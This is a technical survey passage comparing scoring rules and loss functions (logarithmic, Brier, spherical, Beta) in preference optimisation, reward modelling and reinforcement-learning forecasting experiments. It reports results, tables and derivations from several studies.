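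One study compared DPO, SimPO and LN-DPO, all of which use the logistic loss. LN-DPO differs from DPO only in dividing each log-probability ratio by the length of the response, which changes the useful range of β. SimPO also normalises by length, removes the reference model and adds an offset. The offset changes the infinite-data optimum. For example, when η = 0.7, an offset of 1 raises the optimal margin from 0.85 to about 1.43.

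At their best settings, the three methods had nearly the same average reward. DPO beat the starting model on 60.7 per cent of prompts, LN-DPO on about 62 per cent and SimPO on about 64 per cent. Responses were 16 per cent shorter with LN-DPO than with DPO, and 23 per cent shorter with SimPO. Both length-normalised methods also had KL divergences more than 20 per cent lower than DPO's.

The methods differed more when the settings were not ideal. Ahrabian and colleagues found that DPO beat SimPO on 47.5 per cent of prompts when they compared each method's best run, but on 44.3 per cent when they compared the runs at each method's 75th percentile. Many DPO runs did not improve on the starting model.

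Part of this apparent sensitivity comes from the ranges the study searched. DPO's β varied by a factor of 50, from 0.01 to 0.5, while SimPO's varied by a factor of only 2.5, from 1 to 2.5. A wider range is more likely to include poor settings. SimPO also had more chances to reach a high maximum, because the study tried 24 combinations of β and offset for it but only five values of β for DPO. The study supports tuning DPO carefully, but it cannot show how sensitive each method would be over an equally wide range. The study also provides no evidence about the Brier rule, because all three methods use the logistic curve.

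### Over-optimisation in DPO, IPO and hinge models

A win rate can hide changes in how a model distributes its probability. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tracked these changes in Cohere's Command R models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They trained the models with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss on UltraFeedback and a private dataset of more than 100,000 pairs, trying six values of each loss's main hyperparameter. For 433 prompts, a reward model scored the trained model's response and GPT-3.5-Turbo's response. They used σ to convert the difference in scores into a win probability, so the results depend on how well the reward model is calibrated.

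Raising the likelihood of preferred responses did not reliably improve the model, and win probability was usually highest at intermediate likelihoods. A curve with one bend fitted the relationship between likelihood and win probability with a typical error about 25 per cent lower than that of a straight line. A wider gap between preferred and rejected responses did not guarantee better performance either. For the 7-billion-parameter DPO and IPO models with the largest gaps, performance fell after about 1,000 steps, roughly halfway through the single pass over the data.

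IPO's finite target therefore did not prevent over-optimisation. When the regularisation is weak, the target is so far from the reference model that the trained model can start to get worse long before reaching it.

Shi and colleagues also measured the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens, which is high when the model spreads probability evenly among them. Under DPO and IPO, entropy rose and then fell, and the turning point often coincided with the peak in win probability. They interpret the fall as a sign that tokens from the preferred responses had become less likely than other tokens. In the hinge models, entropy kept rising while the total probability of the top ten tokens fell, so the outputs became more random.

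The difference between the hinge models and the others can't be attributed to the scoring rule, because the hinge loss also differed in other ways. It used average log-probabilities per token, while DPO and IPO used totals. Its margin left out the reference model, and it added a term that kept the preferred response likely. DPO and IPO, which differ only in rule and link, showed the same pattern of entropy.

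The choice of metric also affected which training settings looked best. Models that gave preferred responses a higher likelihood scored better on two tests of factual knowledge, but the models with the highest likelihoods did not have the best win probabilities. A developer who chose a setting by win probability could therefore end up with a model that recalls fewer facts. Models with slightly lower likelihoods gave more varied responses.

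### Loss functions for reward models

Losses are easier to compare on reward models, because these models do not generate text and researchers can test their rankings directly. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on about 80,000 carefully selected pairs and compared several losses. They report that the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, the logistic loss on the reward difference, consistently did better than the alternatives.

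Their alternatives include hinge, squared-error and focal losses. None of these isolates the effect of the Brier rule, which would require keeping the logistic link. Focal loss multiplies the logarithmic loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability given to the annotator's choice. Like other weights based on the model's own forecast, this factor moves the optimal forecast away from η, to about 0.58 when γ = 2 and η = 0.7. They also tried dividing the margin by a constant temperature. A reward model can cancel this change by rescaling its rewards, so any difference in the final result would come from optimisation or chance.

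*AdaJudge* (2026) uses a focal version of the Bradley-Terry loss, but it also gives more weight to pairs with stronger preferences, divides the margin by a temperature, and combines the network's internal representations in a new way. Its overall performance therefore does not show whether focal loss is better than the ordinary loss.

The quality of the training data can matter far more than these changes. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a later project focused on collecting better preference data, compares two generations of Bradley-Terry reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B. The average score on seven benchmarks rose from 70.1 to 85.8. The score rose only from 92.5 to 96.4 on RewardBench, which Liu and colleagues used, but from 71.8 to 92.8 on the harder RM-Bench. RewardBench left little room for improvement, so comparing losses on it could miss differences that a harder benchmark would show.

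### Are the losses interchangeable?

The table lists the main comparisons in order of effect size. Researchers tuned β separately for each method in every row except the last, which shows the effect of β. The measures differ, so the effect sizes are only roughly comparable.

| Comparison | What changed | Measure | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic and Savage, Tang and colleagues | scoring rule | win rate on summaries | none visible |
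| DPO and IPO, Gorbatovski and colleagues | scoring rule and link | AlpacaEval 2, 8B | 1.4 |
| DPO and SimPO, Ahrabian and colleagues | length normalisation, reference model and offset | win rate against starting model | about 3 |
| DPO and its forward-KL version, Gorbatovski and colleagues | divergence from the reference model | mathematics, 14B | 4.4 |
| ORPO and ASFT, Gorbatovski and colleagues | pairwise or pointwise loss | AlpacaEval 2, 8B | 7.4 |
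| ASFT with tuned β and with β = 1, Gorbatovski and colleagues | β | win rate on summaries | 43.4 |

There is fairly good evidence that, once a developer has tuned β, pairwise losses are interchangeable for average response quality on ordinary preference data. DPO and IPO gave similar results with several model families, including on mathematics problems whose answers can be verified without a judge. A developer with a limited budget would probably gain more by tuning β or improving the data than by changing the scoring rule.

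The other interpretation is that win rates are too imprecise to show the differences. If two models' win rates each have a standard error of 0.8 points, and these errors are independent, an experiment needs about ten times as many prompts to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap of one point. More prompts would not account for variation between training runs. The published comparisons can therefore rule out large differences but not small ones.

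An average win rate can also hide differences between prompts. Suppose one model beats a competitor on every coding question and loses on every creative one, while another model does the reverse. If the two kinds of question are equally common, both have a 50 per cent win rate.

Win rates also do not measure the accuracy of preference forecasts, which a scoring rule directly affects. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, used the IPO loss to train some models on fixed datasets and others on pairs of their own responses, labelled by a preference model. The models trained on fixed data were better at predicting which response in a pair was preferred, but they wrote worse responses. The two abilities had little correlation. Two losses could therefore produce models with the same win rate that differ in how accurately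 they forecast preferences.

Both interpretations fit the theory. Tuning favours runs that stop before over-optimisation becomes severe, and the losses have similar shapes near the reference model. Differences should be larger when margins grow or labels are unreliable. For example, IPO outperforms DPO on flipped labels, although this has more to do with IPO's link than with its scoring rule.

The comparison of the logistic and Savage losses is the only one in the table that changes just the scoring rule. It used small models, one task and labels from a single judge. A literature search found no 2026 experiment that repeats the comparison on preference data with a current language model.

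## Experiments that vary only the scoring rule

On preference data, only the comparison of the logistic and Savage losses isolates the scoring rule. Forecasting allows cleaner tests. A language model can write its probability for an event as a number, such as 0.15, so the experimenter doesn't need a link function to convert a margin into a probability and can change only the scoring rule.

### Five rules on the same news questions

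*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* reports the most direct test. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events and tested it on 965 others. One question was whether André Ventura would win the Portuguese presidential runoff of February 2026. The model read summaries of news published before a cutoff date, reasoned about them and stated a probability. The outcome then determined the model's reward.

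Each run used one of five scoring rules: logarithmic, Brier, spherical, Beta(2,8) or Beta(8,8). Beta(2,8) puts most weight on probabilities around one eighth, and Beta(8,8) on those around one half. All runs used the same starting model, questions and learning rate, with 200 training steps and eight sampled answers per question. In the test, each model answered every question five times. The table gives the results, with both scores written as losses. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that did not.

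| Training rule | Log loss | Brier score | Calibration error | AUC | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.513 | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.519 | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.527 | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.522 | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.554 | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |
| Untrained | 0.559 | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |

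About 28.5 per cent of the test events happened, so predicting 0.285 for every event would give a Brier score of 0.204. Training lowered the model's score by 0.013 to 0.021, depending on the rule. The scores after training with the logarithmic and Brier rules differed by only 0.0005.

Beta(8,8) did worst, and its weight function may explain why. Its weight at 0.1 is less than a thousandth of its weight at 0.5. Most of these events did not happen, and training moved the forecasts towards low probabilities, where this rule barely penalizes errors. The model's calibration error therefore stayed close to the untrained model's.

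Elliott and colleagues advise fitting a model with the rule that will later grade it. That advice did not work well here for the three spherical and beta rules. Under each one, the models trained with the logarithmic and Brier rules both scored better than the model trained with the rule itself. The advice concerns the best fit a model can reach, but in short runs like these, a rule that gives a weak training signal may leave the model far from that fit.

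Each row of the table comes from a single training run, but the researchers repeated the logarithmic and Brier runs with three random seeds each. On average, the models trained with the logarithmic rule had a lower Brier score than those trained with the Brier rule (0.1651 against 0.1662), which reverses the order in the table. They also had a lower log loss (0.513 against 0.524) and calibration error (0.043 against 0.066). All three models trained with the logarithmic rule had a lower log loss than any of the Brier-trained models, which would happen by chance one time in 20 if the rule made no difference. The experiment gives some evidence that training with the logarithmic rule improves log loss, but none that training with the Brier rule improves the Brier score.

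### Bias, information and noise

Two models can have the same Brier score but make different kinds of errors. The researchers separated these errors with the bias-information-noise split, which Ville Satopää and colleagues introduced in 2021. A forecaster has bias if its probabilities are too high or too low on average. It has information if its probabilities rise and fall with whatever determines the outcomes, and noise if they vary for unrelated reasons. The method fits a statistical model with normally distributed signals to the forecasts, then estimates how much each component contributed to the improvement in the Brier score.

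The next table gives these contributions as percentages of the untrained model's Brier score. A negative figure means that the component got worse.

| Training rule | Bias | Information | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 6.06 | 1.29 | 2.60 | 9.95 |
| Brier | 5.75 | 3.70 | 0.44 | 9.89 |
| Spherical | 6.35 | 2.16 | −0.38 | 8.13 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.63 | 1.90 | 0.36 | 8.89 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.73 | 3.68 | −1.57 | 5.84 |

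Lower bias contributed the most under every rule, although better information contributed almost as much under Beta(8,8). The logarithmic and Brier rules produced almost the same total, but the logarithmic rule made the forecasts less noisy, while the Brier rule made them more informative. This difference also appeared in the runs with three seeds, where the Brier-trained models had more information but also more noise and bias. The two effects seem to cancel in how well the models rank events, since the average AUC was 0.7395 under both rules.

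If this split is right, a developer who can combine several answers to each question should prefer the Brier-trained model, because averaging removes noise but cannot add information. Taking the median of five answers did help that model more, lowering its Brier score from 0.1648 to 0.1610, compared with a drop from 0.1653 to 0.1627 for the model trained with the logarithmic rule. But the Beta(8,8) model, by far the noisiest by this split, gained less than the Brier-trained model. Some of what is classified as noise must therefore persist when the model answers the same question again.

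### How group comparisons use the shape of a rule

The rules produced different models partly because of how reinforcement learning uses the rewards. The experiment used a version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to a question and subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

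Suppose a model samples three answers that give an event probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and the event happens. Under the logarithmic rule, the rewards minus their average are −0.90, +0.20 and +0.71. Under the Brier rule, they are −0.29, +0.03 and +0.27. The logarithmic reward is more sharply curved, so the poor forecast of 0.1 lowers the average further and the middling forecast of 0.3 is reinforced more. As a fraction of the best forecast's above-average reward, the middling forecast's is nearly three times as large under the logarithmic rule as under the Brier rule.

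The rules also emphasise different questions. The next table takes two pairs of forecasts, with the forecasts in each pair 0.08 apart, and shows how much the rewards within each pair differ when the event happens.

| Sampled forecasts | Logarithmic | Brier | Beta(8,8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 and 0.10 | 1.61 | 0.150 | 0.00003 |
| 0.46 and 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.080 | 0.12 |

Under the logarithmic rule, the unlikely event has ten times as much influence as the even-odds event. Under the Brier rule it has about twice as much, and under Beta(8,8) it has almost no influence. No rule gives any signal if all the sampled forecasts are the same.

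Subtracting the group's average reward does not change which forecast is best. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *AlphaBet* that, with G independent samples, the subtraction only multiplies the expected update by 1 − 1/G, or 7/8 for a group of eight. The other samples' rewards do not depend on a given sample's forecast, so subtracting them does not, on average, favour one forecast over another.

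Standard GRPO also divides the rewards by their standard deviation within the group, which changes the best forecast. If the sampled forecasts lie close together, any smooth rule is nearly a straight line over their range. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the line's steepness and leaves only its direction, which is upwards if the event happens and downwards if it does not. A slightly higher forecast then gains as much when the event happens as it loses when it does not, as under the linear score, where the best forecast is always 0 or 1. The division therefore removes most of the difference between the proper rules and makes them all improper. The five-rule experiment avoided this problem by not dividing by the standard deviation.

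Ye and colleagues derived a more general result for events with several possible outcomes and measured the effect in practice. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, to search for news and forecast events, which had about eight possible outcomes on average in the test set. Their Brier score sums the errors for all outcomes, so it can be as high as 2. Without the normalising division, the score was 0.673 after training with the Brier rule and 0.687 after training with the logarithmic rule. With the division, the scores were 0.763 and 0.779. Changing the rule therefore shifted the score by about 0.015, while changing the normalisation shifted it by about 0.09.

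With the Brier rule, roughly half of the gap comes from unreadable answers, which received the worst possible score. The division raised their number from 3 to 121 out of 3,188. With the logarithmic rule, the division hardly changed the number of unreadable answers, so nearly all of the gap comes from worse probabilities. The division had little effect on how often the outcome the model rated most probable was correct.

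The Brier-trained model also had the lower log loss in this experiment, 1.515 against 1.542. In the three-seed comparison on news questions, the logarithmic rule did better on both measures. Neither rule was consistently better across the two experiments.

### Limits of the forecasting experiments

Neither experiment tests the extreme tail of the logarithmic rule, where in theory it differs most from the Brier rule. The five-rule experiment treats any stated probability below 0.001 as 0.001 and any above 0.999 as 0.999, so the logarithmic loss never exceeds 6.9. The rule is still proper but no longer strictly proper, because all forecasts below 0.001 get the same score.

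The limit in *AlphaBet* applies only to the probability of the outcome that occurred, so a forecast of 0 still earns a perfect score if the event does not happen. Ye and colleagues prove that this version is improper. For a yes-or-no event, forecasting 0 earns a better expected score than forecasting the true probability whenever the true probability is below about 0.0027.

The rewards in the five-rule experiment also differ in scale, with a range of about 6.9 under the logarithmic rule and 0.5 under Beta(8,8), but all the runs used the same learning rate. How much this matters depends on the optimiser, because Adam largely cancels a constant factor in the rewards. Tuning the settings separately for each rule might change the ranking of the rules. The models also wrote answers of very different lengths, so the runs used different amounts of computation. The Beta(8,8) model wrote the longest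 answers, so a lack of reasoning does not explain its poor results.

### Rewarding confidence along with correctness

In the forecasting experiments, the researchers choose the event. When a model instead states its confidence in its own answer, it chooses the event by choosing the answer, so the scoring rule can also affect which answer it gives.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* trains a model to give an answer and a confidence. The reward is 1 for a correct answer, minus the Brier loss on the confidence. If the answer is right with probability p and the model honestly reports p, its expected reward is p². A better answer always earns more. With the logarithmic rule, the expected reward is

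p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p).

At p = 0.3, the expected logarithmic reward is −0.31, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. The model therefore earns more from the wrong answer unless it can reach a p of about 0.65. Multiplying the reward for correctness by 5 lowers that threshold to about 0.02, but no finite multiple removes it, because the logarithmic loss has no upper limit.

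This is why the model in the toy task collapsed to invalid answers under the logarithmic reward. It had to predict the next draw from five options after seeing at most five earlier draws, so it usually could not reach a p of 0.65. The Brier-trained model got 34.4 per cent of the predictions right, with a calibration error of 0.02.

The collapse did not occur on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Accuracy was 62.1 per cent with the Brier reward, with a calibration error of 0.03, and 59.5 per cent with the logarithmic reward, with a calibration error of 0.07. These are differences between single models, and the theory predicts a much larger failure than this.

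The same paper also compares scoring rules in a setting closer to reward modelling. The researchers trained separate 7-billion-parameter classifiers to predict whether each answer from a model trained only for correctness was right. One classifier minimised the logarithmic loss and another the Brier loss. Like a reward model, each learned from yes-or-no labels by ordinary gradient descent, without sampling forecasts.

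The logarithmic and Brier losses gave almost equal results on the type of question used in training. Both had a Brier score of 0.22 on HotpotQA, with calibration errors of 0.07 for the logarithmic loss and 0.09 for the Brier loss. In a second experiment, on mathematics problems, all their reported scores were identical to two decimal places.

The two losses differed more on unfamiliar questions, but neither was consistently better. After training on HotpotQA, the average calibration error on other datasets was 0.24 with the logarithmic loss and 0.33 with the Brier loss. After training on mathematics, it was 0.33 with the logarithmic loss and 0.27 with the Brier loss. The results for individual datasets suggest that the HotpotQA classifier trained with the Brier loss was simply less confident on unfamiliar questions. Its calibration error was lower than the other classifier's on SimpleQA (0.06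 against 0.64), where only 12 per cent of the answers were right, but higher on CommonsenseQA (0.42 against 0.18), where 91 per cent were right.

### Scoring rules for text and for sampled answers

A language model also makes forecasts when it predicts text. Ordinary pretraining minimises the logarithmic loss of its forecast for the next token (a word or part of a word). Computing the Brier or spherical score of a whole text would require the probability of every other possible text. In *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024) avoided this by scoring one token at a time, which requires only the probabilities of the tokens in the vocabulary. They reported that replacing the logarithmic loss with either rule, without retuning other settings, improved generated text, including that of LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

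At the start of such training, the Brier rule pulls a model only weakly towards the correct token. If the model spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens, the pull is about 1 under the logarithmic rule and 0.00004 under the Brier rule. The Brier rule is therefore better suited to a model that already predicts text fairly well.

Fan (2026), in *Beyond Sharpening*, applies the Brier rule to the answers a model gives when it attempts the same problem many times. Reinforcement learning on mathematics usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If q(a) is the probability that the model gives answer a, and a* is the right answer, the expected reward is the pass rate q(a*). Seen as a score for the forecast q, this is the linear score again. Fan splits it into two parts:

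q(a*) = ½[2q(a*) − Σ q(a)²] + ½ Σ q(a)².

The expression in brackets is a Brier score in which higher is better. The last term is half the chance that two sampled answers agree, and it grows as the model concentrates on one answer, even a wrong one.

Suppose a model cannot tell two kinds of problem apart, and the correct answer is A for 70 per cent of the problems and B for the rest. Always answering A gives the highest pass rate, but answering A 70 per cent of the time gives the highest Brier score and keeps B available in case the model later learns to distinguish the two kinds.

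Fan's method, Proper Scoring Policy Optimization, removes the last term for the first 80 per cent of training and then gradually restores it. Each sample's reward is 1 if it is correct or 0 if not, minus a penalty equal to the share of the other samples that gave the same answer. Because each reward depends on the other samples, subtracting the group's average now introduces a bias. This bias brings back the removed term with a weight of 1/(G − 1), where G is the group size, or one seventh for a group of eight. Fan rescales the penalty to cancel the bias.

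The logarithmic rule would also avoid the pull towards concentration, but Fan notes that no finite number of samples can give an unbiased estimate of its gradient, which contains 1/q(a*). Pairs of samples are enough for an unbiased estimate of the Brier score's gradient. In *this-that-model-1.0*, Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) use a similar estimate to train a small decision model, but they combine the Brier and logarithmic losses and do not compare them.

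Fan has so far tested the method only in small simulations. In one where the model is slow to learn which problems differ, ordinary GRPO reached 76.9 per cent accuracy with one sample, and at least one of 16 samples was right on 86.6 per cent of problems. Training with the Brier score alone gave 72.3 and 97.8 per cent. Restoring the other term near the end gave 75.4 and 95.8 per cent. These simulations replace an improper rule with a proper one, so they provide little evidence about how to choose between proper rules.

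### What carries over to preference training

The poor performance of Beta(8,8) on news events shows that where a rule puts its weight can matter, but it does not show that Beta(8,8) would do poorly on preference pairs. Preference pairs have no fixed order, so their forecasts are symmetric around one half, and those of small reward models often cluster there. Because Beta(8,8) concentrates its weight near one half, it would miss fewer errors on these pairs than it did on news events. Beta(2,8) has no counterpart in preference training because it is asymmetric and a preference loss must be symmetric.

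The forecasting experiments also differ from preference training in their labels. Each news question has one outcome, just as most preference pairs have one label, but the researchers excluded questions whose outcome was unclear. Preference labels can be mistaken. The strongest practical argument for the Brier rule is that it limits the damage from mistaken labels, which the forecasting experiments do not test.

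These experiments also don't test how the Brier rule treats confident errors in a reward model or in DPO. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.01 to an event that then happens. If the model states that probability directly, the Brier reward rises by 1.98 per unit of probability, close to its maximum rate. With the logistic link, the gradient with respect to the margin is only 0.02, because changing the margin hardly moves a probability so close to zero. Training with the Brier rule can therefore correct a stated forecast, provided that some of the sampled answers are less extreme, but it would do little to correct the same error in preference training.

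Finally, these forecasters have no reference model, and the forecasting runs had no KL penalty. A forecaster can change its stated probability from 0.9 to 0.99 by writing a different number, whereas in DPO with β = 0.1, the same change multiplies the odds of one response against the other by about 26 billion. A small difference in calibration between two rules could therefore have a much larger effect on a language model trained with DPO than on a forecaster. Reward models are closer to the forecasting case because they have no reference model either, and the classifiers in *Beyond Binary Rewards* are the best available guide to their behavior.
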